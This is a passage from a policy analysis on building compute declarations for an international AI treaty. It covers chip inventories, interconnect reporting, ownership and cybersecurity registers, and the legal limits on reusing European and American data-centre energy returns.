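Most of these objections concern efficiency and matter much less for a treaty, which limits what a set of chips could do. A label that ranked data centres by theoretical speed would be unfair to a company that got more work out of slower chips, but theoretical speed is a workable basis for a limit. Treaty drafters can allow for low utilisation by multiplying it by 0.4.

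The point about bottlenecks is stronger. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay under an American export limit. Its TPP is about 15% of an H100's, but its memory is faster, which makes it good at running trained models. A company could own more than 100 H20s and still be under the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. That may be acceptable in a treaty about training, but it would be a serious gap in one that also limited the use of models.

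Operators should probably declare the model and number of their chips and leave the authority to calculate total computing capacity. A technical annex would give each model's official speed, so inspectors would only have to check the model and the number. If the parties later decided to count 8-bit operations or give weight to memory, the authority could recalculate every entry without asking every operator for new data, as it would have to if it held only the old totals.

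### A chip inventory

A usable inventory needs one entry for each chip model at each site, giving the exact model, the number of chips, their serial numbers, the date they arrived and a log of later movements.

The model has to be the manufacturer's full product name, because "H100" covers several products. The version in DGX servers performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the version on a standard plug-in card about 756 trillion. If an operator using the cards wrote only "H100", an authority that assumed the DGX version would overestimate the site's capacity by almost a third.

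The annex should state what counts as one chip for every model it lists. NVIDIA first announced its Vera Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting the two large pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs. It now counts each package as one GPU and calls the rack the NVL72. Without a definition, two honest operators with identical racks could report different totals, one declaring 72 chips and the other 144.

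Serial numbers let an inspector check the inventory. NVIDIA's management software displays the number printed on each board, so an operator can export a list for a whole site without opening any machines. An inspector can pick numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 chips but has moved 100 of them elsewhere. A random sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. If the operator had moved only 16, the inspector would need to check about 170 to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. The inspector should read the printed label as well as the software's output, since a determined operator could alter either.

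Some states may refuse to hand over serial numbers, which could reveal suppliers and the timing of purchases. They could declare batches instead, such as "512 H100s delivered on 3 March under one invoice". Inspectors could count the chips in a batch, but they could not tell whether the same chips had been at another site a week earlier. Batch declarations might be enough for a first agreement between states that mainly want totals.

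The form should record the date of delivery rather than installation. Uninstalled chips can be running within weeks, and if the form used the installation date, a company could keep chips off the register by leaving them in a warehouse indefinitely.

Operators move AI chips fairly often because the chips break. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty GPUs caused well over 100 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. Operators send some faulty chips back under warranty and receive replacements with new serial numbers. The log should therefore give a date, a reason and a destination for every departure. For disposals, it should also name the company that destroyed the chip and include the treaty body's certificate of destruction.

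### Matching the inventory with other records

Operators already keep most of this information for their own purposes. Accountants need a list of assets to calculate depreciation, technicians need to know which rack a faulty server is in, and manufacturers normally ask for a serial number before honouring a warranty. Most of these records also have a counterpart at another company, which makes them useful to a regulator.

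| Inventory field | Operator's own record | Record at another company or agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model and count | Purchase orders, list of assets | Sales records of the server maker and chip maker |
| Serial numbers | Management software, warranty registrations | Manufacturer's shipping and warranty lists |
| Arrival date | Delivery notes | Carrier's records, customs declarations |
| Transfers | Sale and lease contracts | Buyer's own inventory, export licences |
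| Disposals | Recycling certificates | Recycler's or manufacturer's returns records |

The comparison is simple bookkeeping:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium and call the difference between the expected and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal in a nuclear plant because material sticks to pipes and measurements are imprecise. Chips can be counted one by one, so the difference for them should be zero.

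Suppose a company had no AI chips in January and declares 1,100 H100s in December, while sellers' records show that it bought 1,200 during the year. Its log lists 40 warranty returns and 25 replacements, so it should have 1,185. The regulator can ask about the other 85. They may be in transit or in a subsidiary's building, but the company would have to show where. If the records included serial numbers, the company would also have to account for those specific chips.

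Chips can be hard to trace through sales records. NVIDIA sells most of its chips to server makers, which sell servers to distributors or cloud companies, so a regulator may need records from three firms to follow one chip. Many of those firms are in other countries and would have no duty to provide records. Second-hand sales leave fewer records. Google and Amazon design AI chips largely for their own data centres. The chips they keep have no sales records, so the regulator would have to start from the factory's output.

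The European experience with server scores also suggests that facility operators would have trouble getting an inventory from their tenants. According to Uptime Institute, some tenants refused to supply capacity figures, saying they had no legal duty to, and some would not accept contract clauses requiring it. Uptime recommends that equipment owners report directly to the European database and identify the building where the equipment is housed. It suggests a reporting threshold of 200 or 250 kW of rated IT power per owner, equivalent to roughly 160 to 200 H100s. This is better than the present 500 kW per site, but still at least ten times the draft treaty's limit.

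### Tracking chips or tracking sites

Regulators may not need a register of data centres if they can track chips from the factory to the rack. Scher and Thiergart lean towards this view, partly because so few companies make AI chips. Regulators can count every chip as it leaves the factory, including those bound for rooms too small to appear in any energy register, so the method still works if a developer spreads its training over many small sites.

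Inspectors can only check a chip register by visiting the buildings that hold the chips. Because chips can be moved between buildings, a list of sites is a more stable basis for planning inspections.

Factory records will be of limited use for chips that companies have already bought. Outsiders can tell who owns most of these chips but not where they are, so the owners would have to declare the locations, and someone would have to visit the buildings.

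A list of sites is also better than the chip register for finding undeclared chips, because checking the register's entries won't reveal chips that are missing from it. A regulator could look for buildings with a large power supply and no declared chips, and ask what the electricity is for. Scher and Thiergart's data-centre registry would partly meet this need.

The chip list and the site list work best together. Each chip entry would include a site number, and each site entry would show the total for the chips at that site. Moving a chip between sites would change one line in the chip list and the totals for both sites. An energy register can supply site numbers for larger buildings, but chip owners would have to register smaller buildings themselves.

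### Why traffic figures do not describe a cluster

A chip inventory does not show which chips can work together. The traffic entries on the 2024 European form, which the Commission plans to delete, measure only data entering and leaving the computer room, so they would not have shown this either.

Two rooms each contain 128 H100 chips, in 16 servers of eight. In the first room, each server has eight 400 Gbit/s network ports, giving it 3,200 Gbit/s to the other servers. In the second, each server has a single 25 Gbit/s port. Each room has a 10 Gbit/s external connection, so both operators would report a bandwidth of 1.25 gigabytes per second and their returns would look the same.

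Suppose each room trains a model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. Every server works through a different batch of text for five seconds and then shares its corrections with the others. At 16 bits per parameter, one set of corrections is 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. Sending it takes a tenth of a second in the first room and about 13 seconds in the second. Real systems send the data in a more complicated pattern, but the ratio is similar. The chips spend 2% of their time waiting in the first room and more than 70% in the second, so for training the second room is closer to sixteen separate servers than to one cluster.

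The outside connection matters when a developer wants to train one model across both rooms. At 10 Gbit/s, a set of corrections takes 32 seconds to reach the other room, which is far too slow to repeat after every five-second step. But the rooms can exchange corrections less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents. If the two rooms exchanged corrections once every 500 steps, or about every 42 minutes, the 32-second transfer would take up little more than 1% of their time.

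This method still depends on fast links inside each room, because the servers there exchange corrections after every step. A treaty body would therefore want to know about the fast links, to judge how much each site can contribute, and about the slower links between sites, to judge which sites could cooperate.

Traffic totals would not reveal such cooperation. Each room would send about 500 terabytes a year, but the European entry is in exabytes, so the operator would add only 0.0005 to the figure. The average flow would be about 126 Mbit/s, roughly the rate needed for perhaps 25 people to watch high-definition video. The 10 Gbit/s connection is also below the draft treaty's threshold of 25 Gbit/s. The treaty would cover the two rooms as one cluster only because it also counts chips networked to work together, and the authority would have to learn of this arrangement from the operator or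 an inspection.

Uptime Institute reported that operators were unsure where to measure traffic and that colocation companies do not manage their tenants' networks. The regulation allowed operators to use figures from telecommunications companies. A treaty form could do the same, because a company that leases out a fibre line between two data centres has its own record of the line's capacity and endpoints.

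### Questions about links

An operator could describe the connections at a site in three short answers, starting with the links inside a server. These are the fastest, and the chip maker usually supplies them. In a DGX H100, they join eight chips at 3,600 Gbit/s per chip in each direction, nine times the speed of a 400 Gbit/s network port. In NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, they join 72 chips across 18 separate trays, so it is unclear what counts as one server. The operator should therefore report how many chips these links join and the speed per chip.

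For links between servers, the operator would give the number and speed of each server's network ports and list the servers that share a network. The authority could then work out the largest group of chips able to train together. The answer should include installed but unconnected ports, because a technician can connect them in minutes. It should also include the model and number of the network switches, which an inspector can count and compare with purchase records. This would matter a great deal under Scher and Thiergart's possible limit on links between groups of 128 chips.

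The operator would list every private or leased line to another building with AI chips, along with the line's capacity and the other building's site number. It would report the capacity of its ordinary internet connection separately. The operator should also state whether its chips had worked on a joint task with any other site since the last report. Link capacity is a poor guide to this, because *DiLoCo* describes a way to train a model across poorly connected sites. The answer would be hard to verify, but a false one would be a clear violation.

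Operators should report all speeds in gigabits per second in one direction. The European form used gigabytes, which are eight times as large, and NVIDIA advertises the links inside its servers by adding both directions together. An authority should not rely on operators to convert the figures, since many seem to have confused watts with kilowatts.

### The American cluster rules

The United States came close to having a register of clusters defined by computing power and network speed. Executive Order 14110 required any company, individual or organisation, not just cloud providers, that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote a permanent definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively" connected by networking of more than 100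 Gbit/s, and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

"Transitively" means that if server A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between them. Without the word, an operator could argue that a hall of 5,000 servers was thousands of small clusters.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. It kept the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the limit for network speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It also excluded "sparsity" from the calculation of operations per second. Sparsity is the assumption that a chip can skip some of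 the numbers, and it doubles the speed on many datasheets. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most about 15 companies.

The order was revoked four months later, and the bureau never issued a final rule. Neither text therefore shows how well such definitions work in practice, but treaty drafters could borrow wording from both and avoid their mistakes.

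The proposed rule mistakenly left out the length of the numbers used in the calculations. About 101,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but about 50,500 are enough on 8-bit numbers. With Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, the figure drops to about 5,700, or 80 racks. The same threshold could therefore mean a site with 129 MW of IT power or one with 17.5 MW. The rule also did not specify whether its network condition applied to each port or to the server's total. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports has 1,600 Gbit/s in total, but no single port above 300 Gbit/s. The draft treaty avoids this problem by adding up the links.

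A total for each cluster was enough to show a government which companies had the largest clusters, but without chip models or counts, an inspector would have had little to check. A treaty form could take the idea of transitive connection, the quarterly schedule and the advance notice of new clusters from the American texts, and add the chip inventory to support the totals.

### A specimen entry

The entry below is for an invented site with the same equipment as the colocation building described earlier. The tenant installed 196 DGX H100 AI servers on 1 July 2026 and has one more in storage as a spare, whose eight chips count towards the total. In October the tenant returned a faulty server to the manufacturer, after giving the 14 days' notice that the draft treaty requires, and received a replacement in November.

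The tenant also has 512 H100s at another site, 0017, and leases a 100 Gbit/s line between the two sites. The draft treaty would treat them as one cluster of 2,088 H100-equivalents because the line is faster than 25 Gbit/s. The executive order's definition would have counted them separately because they are in different buildings, and each would have been far too small to report.

| Field | Specimen entry, 31 December 2026 | 2024 European form, return for 2026 |
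|---|---|---|
| Site location | Site 0042: 14 Harbour Road, Northhaven; hall 2, rows A to F | Municipality code |
| Facility operator | Northhaven Colocation | Northhaven Colocation |
| Compute operator | Larkfield AI (tenant) | No entry |
| Installed IT power | 2,999 kW, including 1,999 kW of AI servers | About 2,000 kW, averaged over the year |
| Chip model | NVIDIA H100 SXM, 80 GB | No entry |
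| Chip count | 1,576: 1,568 in use and 8 in a spare server | No entry |
| Serial numbers | List of 1,576 numbers attached | No entry |
| Total computing power | 1,576 H100-equivalents | SERT score for the ordinary processors |
| Links within a server | 8 chips, 3,600 Gbit/s per chip | No entry |
| Links between servers | Eight 400 Gbit/s ports per server; 196 servers on one network | No entry |
| Links to other sites | 100 Gbit/s leased line to site 0017, since 1 July; no joint tasks | Included in the total bandwidth below |
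| Internet connection | 40 Gbit/s | 11.3 gigabytes per second each way, averaged over the year |
| Arrivals | 1 July: 1,576 chips, new; 2 November: 8 chips, warranty replacement | No entry |
| Departures | 14 October: 8 chips, returned to manufacturer; notice given 30 September | No entry |

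## Identifying who controls the computing equipment

The specimen entry lists Larkfield AI as the compute operator. The European return for the same building gives names and contact details for the owner and the facility operator, but has no separate place for the compute operator. The compute operator's name still appears on the return if one company runs both the building and the chips.

### Whose name is on the return

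Whether the operator named in a return controls the computing equipment depends on which of the three types of data centre it runs. An AI developer that trains models in its own data centre would report as an enterprise operator, so a treaty body would have the name it needs.

A cloud company that rents out AI chips in its own building would report as a co-hosting operator. Its return names the company, which can switch the chips off, but not the customers who decide what the chips compute.

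At a colocation site, the energy report identifies the landlord, who may never have seen a list of the tenants' equipment.

The European Commission's regulation defines "colocation customer" and "co-hosting customer" but does not require the name of either. Legislators could therefore add a field for these names without writing new definitions.

According to the European Commission's 2025 assessment, 54% of the data centres that reported in the first round were colocation sites, 29% were enterprise sites and 16% were co-hosting sites. Fewer than a third of the returns therefore name a company that clearly controls the computing as well as the building. These shares are approximate because the type was missing or invalid in 7.3% of returns, and a table for Germany splits only 230 of the country's 335 returns by type. Operators also choose the type that matches a site's main business, so a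 landlord that rents out a few servers of its own would still report as a colocation operator, with a note about the other service.

### Anonymous figures from tenants

The rule allows but does not require landlords to collect their tenants' figures anonymously, which they could do with a web form that does not ask for tenants' names. This option is reasonable because a tenant's server count can show a competitor how fast the tenant is growing, and some landlords compete with their own tenants by renting out servers.

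Anonymity does not affect an energy average. If three tenants report 6 million, 3 million and 1.5 million kWh, the site's IT energy is 10.5 million kWh regardless of who sent which figure. But if three anonymous tenants reported 1,000, 400 and 168 H100s, a treaty body would know the site's total, 1,568, but not whether the tenant with 1,000 chips also had 1,000 in each of nine other buildings. Nor could anyone ask the right tenant about a figure that looked wrong.

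The landlord still knows who its tenants are, because it has their leases and usually meters their electricity. An inspector with a legal right to see those records could identify the tenants. It would be better for a treaty to have tenants report directly to the authority, as Uptime Institute has recommended for server data. The authority would then know which tenant each figure came from, without the landlord seeing the figures.

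### A landlord, a cloud company and an AI developer

Suppose Larkfield AI had rented its chips instead of buying them. Northhaven Colocation runs the building. Brightwater Cloud, a local subsidiary of an American group, leases hall 2 and installs 1,568 H100s there. Larkfield rents 1,024 of them for a month, and Brightwater rents out the rest to smaller customers.

The table shows what an official would learn about each company from the European return and which fields would fill the gaps.

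| Party | In the European return | Fields to add |
|---|---|---|
| Northhaven Colocation, the landlord | Name and contact details | Company registration number |
| Brightwater Cloud, the tenant | No name; its electricity is part of the site's total | Each tenant's name and registration number, its hall, contracted power and lease dates |
| Larkfield AI, the cloud customer | Nothing | Each large customer's name and registration number, the chips it rented, start and end dates |
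| Their parent companies | Nothing, unless the parent is the building's owner | Ultimate parent's name, country of incorporation and country of headquarters |

In this example, Brightwater controls the chips and Larkfield decides what runs on them, so neither fully fits the term "compute operator", which implies a company that does both. Brightwater should probably file the chip inventory, because it has the serial numbers and the right to end the rental. But a ban on large training runs would mainly target Larkfield, so Brightwater's entry would have to name Larkfield as a customer.

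A cloud company may have thousands of customers, most of them irrelevant to a treaty. The form could cover only customers that exceed a set number of chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours of use). At 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, an H100 would need about 7,000 hours to perform 10²² operations, the threshold for monitoring in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Larkfield's 1,024 chips would use 7,000 chip-hours in about seven hours.

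They would reach the draft treaty's ban limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A rental of that length could begin and end between two of the treaty's 90-day updates, so the form should list every large customer since the last report. If it listed only customers on the reporting date, Larkfield could finish a prohibited run without ever appearing on it.

### Parent companies and their countries

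Larkfield could also stay below the chip-hour limit by renting through several subsidiaries or from several cloud companies. The authority could add those rentals together only if each entry named the renter's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

The form should ask for both the country where the parent company is legally registered and the country where it has its headquarters, because the place of registration is often a poor guide to who runs the company. Alibaba, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. The American chip-export rules of October 2023 used the country where a buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters, which would be a sensible model for a treaty.

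The parent's country also matters because a compute declaration covers equipment on a state's territory or under its control. The state where Northhaven's building stands would declare Brightwater's 1,568 chips, and the United States might declare them too, because an American group controls them. Unless both entries gave the same site, the treaty body could count the chips twice, for a total of 3,136.

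### Cybersecurity registers

Another reason governments have started to list data-centre companies is that an outage can shut down hospitals or banks. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, covers both cloud companies and data-centre providers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must keep a registry of both and give national authorities access on request, according to the article reproduced in RGPD's *Registry of entities*.

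Companies had to register under the NIS2 Directive by 17 January 2025. The required details include the company's name, sector, type and main address, according to The Art of Service's compliance guide *NIS2 Directive Art.27.2*. The directive also requires contact details and a list of the member states where the company provides services.

In the example, Northhaven should be in the registry as a data-centre provider and Brightwater as a cloud provider. This improves on the energy return, but the registry does not connect the two companies, because it lists head offices and not the buildings where companies keep their equipment. Larkfield would probably be absent, since developing AI models is not a listed activity. The directive also leaves out data centres that companies run only for themselves.

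National laws are incomplete as well. The deadline for adopting them was October 2024, but France had not passed its bill by June 2026, according to the country guide *NIS2 across the EU* (2026). Ireland did not publish a bill until 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*. The Irish delay could matter more than the country's size suggests, because cloud companies register where they have their main establishment in the EU, and several large American ones run their European business from Ireland.

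The United Kingdom is outside the European database, so a new list would be more useful to an official there. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate landlords, since it covers companies that provide the physical structure for IT equipment, together with supporting infrastructure such as power or cooling. As introduced, the bill applies from 1 MW of rated IT load, or 10 MW for enterprise sites.

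Operators would have three months from their designation to send their details to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The UK Government's *Data centres*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, lists these as the operating company's name, address, contact information and nominated representative, but does not mention the address of each site. Ministers could add site addresses and tenants' names through secondary legislation, which would be much easier than passing a new act.

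The number of companies is manageable. SDxCentral's *UK's communications watchdog Ofcom could regulate data centers* cites a government count of 224 colocation data centres run by 68 operators. The high threshold for enterprise sites is a bigger problem. An AI developer could run about 7,000 H100s in its own 9 MW building without appearing on Ofcom's list, even though the operator's name would be most useful for this type of site.

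After a serious incident, the bill would require a data-centre operator to identify the customers probably affected and tell them what happened, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). An operator could hardly do this without keeping an up-to-date customer list. Ofcom would not automatically receive the list, but operators would already have it if an authority later asked for customers' names.

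The bill also covers cloud companies, which would give their details to a different regulator, the Information Commission. Its definition of a "cloud computing service" requires that customers can obtain the service on demand and without assistance. A developer's negotiated two-year contract for an entire cluster might not meet this definition, which could therefore exclude the largest AI rentals.

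None of these duties applies yet. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. After the bill becomes law, the government must still bring the data-centre rules into force through secondary legislation.

Singapore is further along, with its parliament having passed a law that will require licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Licensing should identify the companies responsible for about 47 sites, though a building's licence need not identify its tenants.

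### Company ownership registers

An official who already has a company's name can use ownership registers to find out who owns or controls it. The registers are much less useful for finding data-centre companies. British data centres have no industrial classification of their own (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*), so nobody can search the companies register for that line of business.

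Many governments keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The British register is public and covers anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. In the EU, a November 2022 court ruling ended general public access to the registers, though authorities can still search them. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to its register.

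These registers exist mainly to catch money launderers, so they list individuals. A cloud company listed on a stock exchange may have no shareholder with more than 25%, and its entry would then contain little information about who controls it. A treaty body would usually be more interested in the parent company.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is better suited to identifying who controls the equipment. It is a 20-character code that financial regulators require for many transactions, and its public database lists each company's direct and ultimate parents. The ultimate parent is the highest company in the chain that prepares consolidated accounts, which auditors normally check. Companies can decline to name a parent on certain grounds, and a young AI developer may have no LEI at all. A treaty form could require every landlord, tenant and large customer to get an LEI.

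### Large electricity users

Texas has a register that ties companies to particular computing sites. Under a 2023 state law and a rule from November 2024, cryptocurrency mines on the main Texas grid must register with the Public Utility Commission if they use more than 75 MW and can cut a sizeable part of their demand when asked. Owners must report each mine's location, ownership and electricity demand.

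The register is a useful precedent because it succeeded where the federal emergency survey of miners failed. Texas lawmakers passed a statute first, and the commission then adopted its rule through the ordinary procedure. But the 75 MW threshold is very high, equivalent to about 43,000 H100s at 1.75 kW of site power per chip.

The register also covers only cryptocurrency. Several mining companies have converted buildings to AI hosting, and a site that stopped mining altogether would no longer have to register, even if it used as much power as before. The planned federal registry of customers above 50 MW would not have this gap, because it depends on electricity demand and not on what the computers do. It would still list the electricity customer, which at a colocation site is normally the landlord.

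| Register | Status in early December 2026 | Companies listed | Sites listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 registry | In force, with some national laws late | Data-centre and cloud providers | No |
| UK data-centre duties | Bill before Parliament | Data-centre operators | Not among the basic fields |
| Beneficial-ownership registers | In force in the UK and EU; American companies exempt in the US | Most registered companies and their owners | No |
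| LEI database | In operation | Companies with a code, and their parents | No |
| Texas mining register | In force | Owners of large cryptocurrency mines | Yes |

### A shared site identifier

To combine these registers with energy returns, an official needs a reliable way to recognise the same building in each. Names and addresses are not enough, because one register might list "Northhaven Colocation", another "Northhaven DC 2 Ltd" and a third only the head office's street address.

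The European database already has a code for identifying data centres, the ReferenceID. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions on the European database on data centres* (2024) explains that the code should refer to the same physical data centre every year, even if the operator's name or email address changes. Each member state can choose its own format. The suggested format, such as LU-0001-001, has two letters for the country (here Luxembourg), four digits for the operator and three for the site.

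The suggested format causes a problem when a building is sold. If Northhaven sold a building with the code LU-0008-003, the new owner would have to either keep a code containing Northhaven's number or take a new one and lose the link with earlier returns. A treaty identifier should therefore contain no information about the operator. The treaty would also need a second code for the campus, to link the separate returns from a shared site.

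A site code alone would not connect the energy return to the NIS2 registry, which lists only companies. The official would also need a company code, such as the LEI, and a record containing both codes. The tenant list proposed above would be that record. For example, the energy return for LU-0008-003 would give Northhaven's name and the site's power, and the tenant list would add Brightwater and its LEI under the same site code. The official could then use the LEI to find Brightwater's American parent in the LEI database and, if ENISA's registry also recorded LEIs, Brightwater's contact details there.

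Larkfield's name would come only from Brightwater's list of large customers, because no existing register records who rents AI chips. Legal limits on data sharing could also block some of these links. A building below the energy-reporting threshold would normally have no ReferenceID, so anyone declaring chips there would first have to apply for a site code.

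## Choosing a legal route from energy reporting to treaty declarations

An energy ministry might hold the name, location and power of every large data centre that has reported, but have no right to give them to the officials preparing a treaty declaration. The laws under which operators report limit who may see the reports and what the state may do with them. A government lawyer would have to decide whether officials may use existing reports for the declaration, and whether the same laws let them ask operators about chips.

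### Using European returns that already exist

Article 5 of the 2024 regulation lets only the European Commission and the member state concerned read an individual return, and both must keep it confidential. The Commission tied the confidentiality duty to two laws on public access to documents, which let authorities refuse requests that would harm a company's commercial interests. Those laws deal with requests from the public, such as journalists, campaigners and competitors, and do not settle what happens when one ministry asks another for a file.

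The article gives access to "Member States" without naming a ministry, so a lawyer could argue that the energy ministry may share an energy return with officials working on the treaty, as long as they also keep it confidential. The argument seems reasonable, but a cautious ministry would probably want a clearer legal basis for a national declaration.

Sending a return to a treaty body or a foreign government would be much harder to defend, because Article 5 gives neither access. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to file their registers with an international technical body, so a declaration that copied individual returns would breach the current regulation.

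Some of the same information may be available without breaching confidentiality. An operator can agree to let the ministry pass on its return, though the operators that agree will tend to be those with nothing to hide. The public label should help more. The March draft of the amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would lift confidentiality from whatever the label shows, in the form shown there. If the adopted text kept this clause, a treaty official could freely use a site's name and size band.

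A member state may also collect the same facts under its own law, as Germany does. The Dutch government published the returns it collected, but this did not settle whether the EU rule allows publication.

Article 5 also lets statisticians reuse the aggregated data for European statistics. This permission is of little use to a treaty official because aggregated data doesn't include the figures for each site that a site-by-site declaration requires.

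### Statistical confidentiality

Statistical confidentiality is stricter than the secrecy in Article 5, because it limits how an authority uses data as well as who sees them. Under EU Regulation 223/2009, statistics offices may use confidential data only for statistical purposes unless the respondent has clearly agreed to another use. The rule also covers data that an office obtains from another authority's records.

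Suppose the energy ministry sends a copy of Northhaven Colocation's return to the national statistics office. The ministry's copy is still subject to Article 5, but the office's copy is also subject to the statistical rule. The office can receive administrative data but cannot release it for administrative use, so it could not give its copy to an official checking Northhaven's compliance with a treaty.

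This may soon affect many more returns. In its March draft, the European Commission wants to make the database a main source for Eurostat's figures on data-centre energy use, so that operators do not report twice. That does no harm as long as the energy ministry keeps its own copy. But if a government had its statistics office collect the data for both energy reporting and statistics to save money, it could lose the right to use them for a treaty.

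American law has a similar rule with heavier penalties. Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) in 2002 and renewed it in 2018. The act applies when a statistical agency collects information under a promise to use it only for statistics. The agency may not use identifiable answers for regulation, law enforcement or anything else that affects a particular respondent's rights, unless the respondent consents. An official who knowingly discloses such answers commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

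The EIA does not promise CIPSEA protection on every form. Where it doesn't, the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires it to give company-level data to other federal agencies that request them for official use, which may include regulation or law enforcement. CIPSEA expressly overrides the older energy laws for data that the EIA has promised to protect. Whether the Commerce Department can obtain a particular answer about a data centre could therefore depend on the notice printed on the form.

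It is not yet clear which of these rules covers the data-centre surveys. In its April letter to Senator Warren, the EIA cites the general clearance for testing questionnaires and the Paperwork Reduction Act, but no confidentiality law. The pilot results will not be official statistics, but that status describes their quality and does not mean the EIA may share them. The EIA plans to publish Form EIA-872 data only in aggregate, which is consistent with either rule. An official should look for a confidentiality notice on the form before assuming that the answers can or cannot be shared.

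The EIA could also split the form by how the data may be used. CIPSEA requires a statistical agency to distinguish any data it may use for non-statistical purposes, and to tell the public before it collects them. The EIA could put each site's name, address and design capacity in that category, and promise to use the energy figures only for statistics. This would give treaty officials a lawful list of sites while keeping the protection companies care about most. Anyone who wants this split would need to request it during the comment period, because the EIA cannot withdraw a promise after companies have answered.

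### Which questions an energy law can justify

Energy returns contain no chip counts, so permission to share old returns would not provide them. A government needs a legal power to ask for chip counts, and the purpose of the law granting that power limits what it can ask for.

The Commission's power comes from Article 33(3) of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which lets it set up a scheme for rating the sustainability of data centres. The 2024 regulation covers information "necessary for the establishment" of that scheme. Its recitals list energy consumption, power utilisation, temperature settings, waste heat, water and renewable energy as things to measure. Their broadest wording refers to "evidence-based planning and decision making" by governments, but a recital cannot enlarge the power in the directive.

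An operator could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a question that goes beyond this power. The court can also annul an act for "misuse of powers", which means using a power for a purpose other than the one legislators granted it for. Misuse is difficult to prove, but it would be easier with an email in which an official admitted that the energy reason for a chip question was a pretext.

Some treaty fields have an honest energy reason and others have none.

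| Declaration field | Possible energy reason | Could an energy form include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip models and counts | They largely determine power demand and work done per kilowatt-hour | Probably |
| Total computing power | Needed to measure the efficiency of IT equipment | Probably |
| Street address | Planning grid connections and waste-heat reuse | Possibly |
| Tenants' names | Finding out who controls the equipment's energy use | Doubtful |
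| Links to other sites | Network equipment uses some electricity | Doubtful |
| Serial numbers | None | No |
| Notice before moving chips | None | No |
| Parent companies and their countries | None | No |

The Commission could collect the core data for a declaration on energy grounds, but not the data an inspector would need to detect a false one. Article 5 would still prevent a treaty body from seeing whatever the Commission could lawfully collect. Legislators would have to grant one power to collect the missing data and a separate power to share data with the treaty body.

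Collecting declarations for security purposes is also difficult in the EU because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission does collect declarations for a security treaty in one field. Nuclear operators report their uranium and plutonium to it, and it forwards the reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But it does this under the Euratom Treaty, which gave it safeguards powers from the start, and an energy-efficiency directive would be a poor legal basis for compute declarations by comparison.

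### The exemption for defence sites

The March draft's exemption for defence and civil-protection data centres makes sense in an energy scheme. If a government left out a 20 MW military data centre, the 3,739 MW that European operators reported for 2023 would be too low by about 0.5%, and the average PUE would hardly change.

In a compute declaration, the same omission could defeat the treaty. At 1.28 kW of server power per chip, 20 MW can power about 15,700 H100s. Running 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation, these chips would exceed the draft treaty's ban limit of 10²⁴ operations in under two days.

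The exemption's ambiguous wording widens the gap. It covers a data centre that "is used for, or provides its services exclusively with the final aim of," supporting defence and civil protection. If "exclusively" applies only to the second half, a commercial cloud centre with one army contract could claim to be "used for" defence. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the scheme's purpose, but an operator could rely on it for years before a court ruled.

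The exemption applies anywhere in the EU, so a data centre in one country that serves another country's army would file nothing, and the state responsible for declaring it might not know what it contained. Operators also do not have to register that they are claiming the exemption, so neither the Commission nor a treaty partner could count the exempt sites.

A rival government would have to assume the worst about all of them. It would also notice that a state could keep a prohibited training run out of its declaration by moving the run into a building with a defence contract.

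Governments can solve this without repealing the exemption, which removes a duty only under energy law. A treaty could still require each state to declare its own military clusters directly, through the defence ministry, with special arrangements for inspections. A state cannot file its energy register as a complete declaration, because the register may omit these clusters.

### Three routes

Officials could add treaty questions to the energy form, keep a separate compute register that shares site identifiers with the energy register, or create a new regime that reuses only the site list and definitions from energy reporting.

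| | Amended energy form | Linked compute register | New regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal change | Commission regulation for chip counts; new legislation for sharing them and for most other fields | New law, with a clause letting the energy ministry share named entries | Law implementing the treaty, with permission to copy the site list once |
| Speed | About 20 months for the latest amendment | Probably one to two years | Slow from nothing, but quick if the law and forms are ready in advance |
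| Burden on companies | One form, mostly for landlords | Two forms, with site details entered once | Two forms, with some repetition |
| Risk to the energy scheme | High | Moderate | Low |

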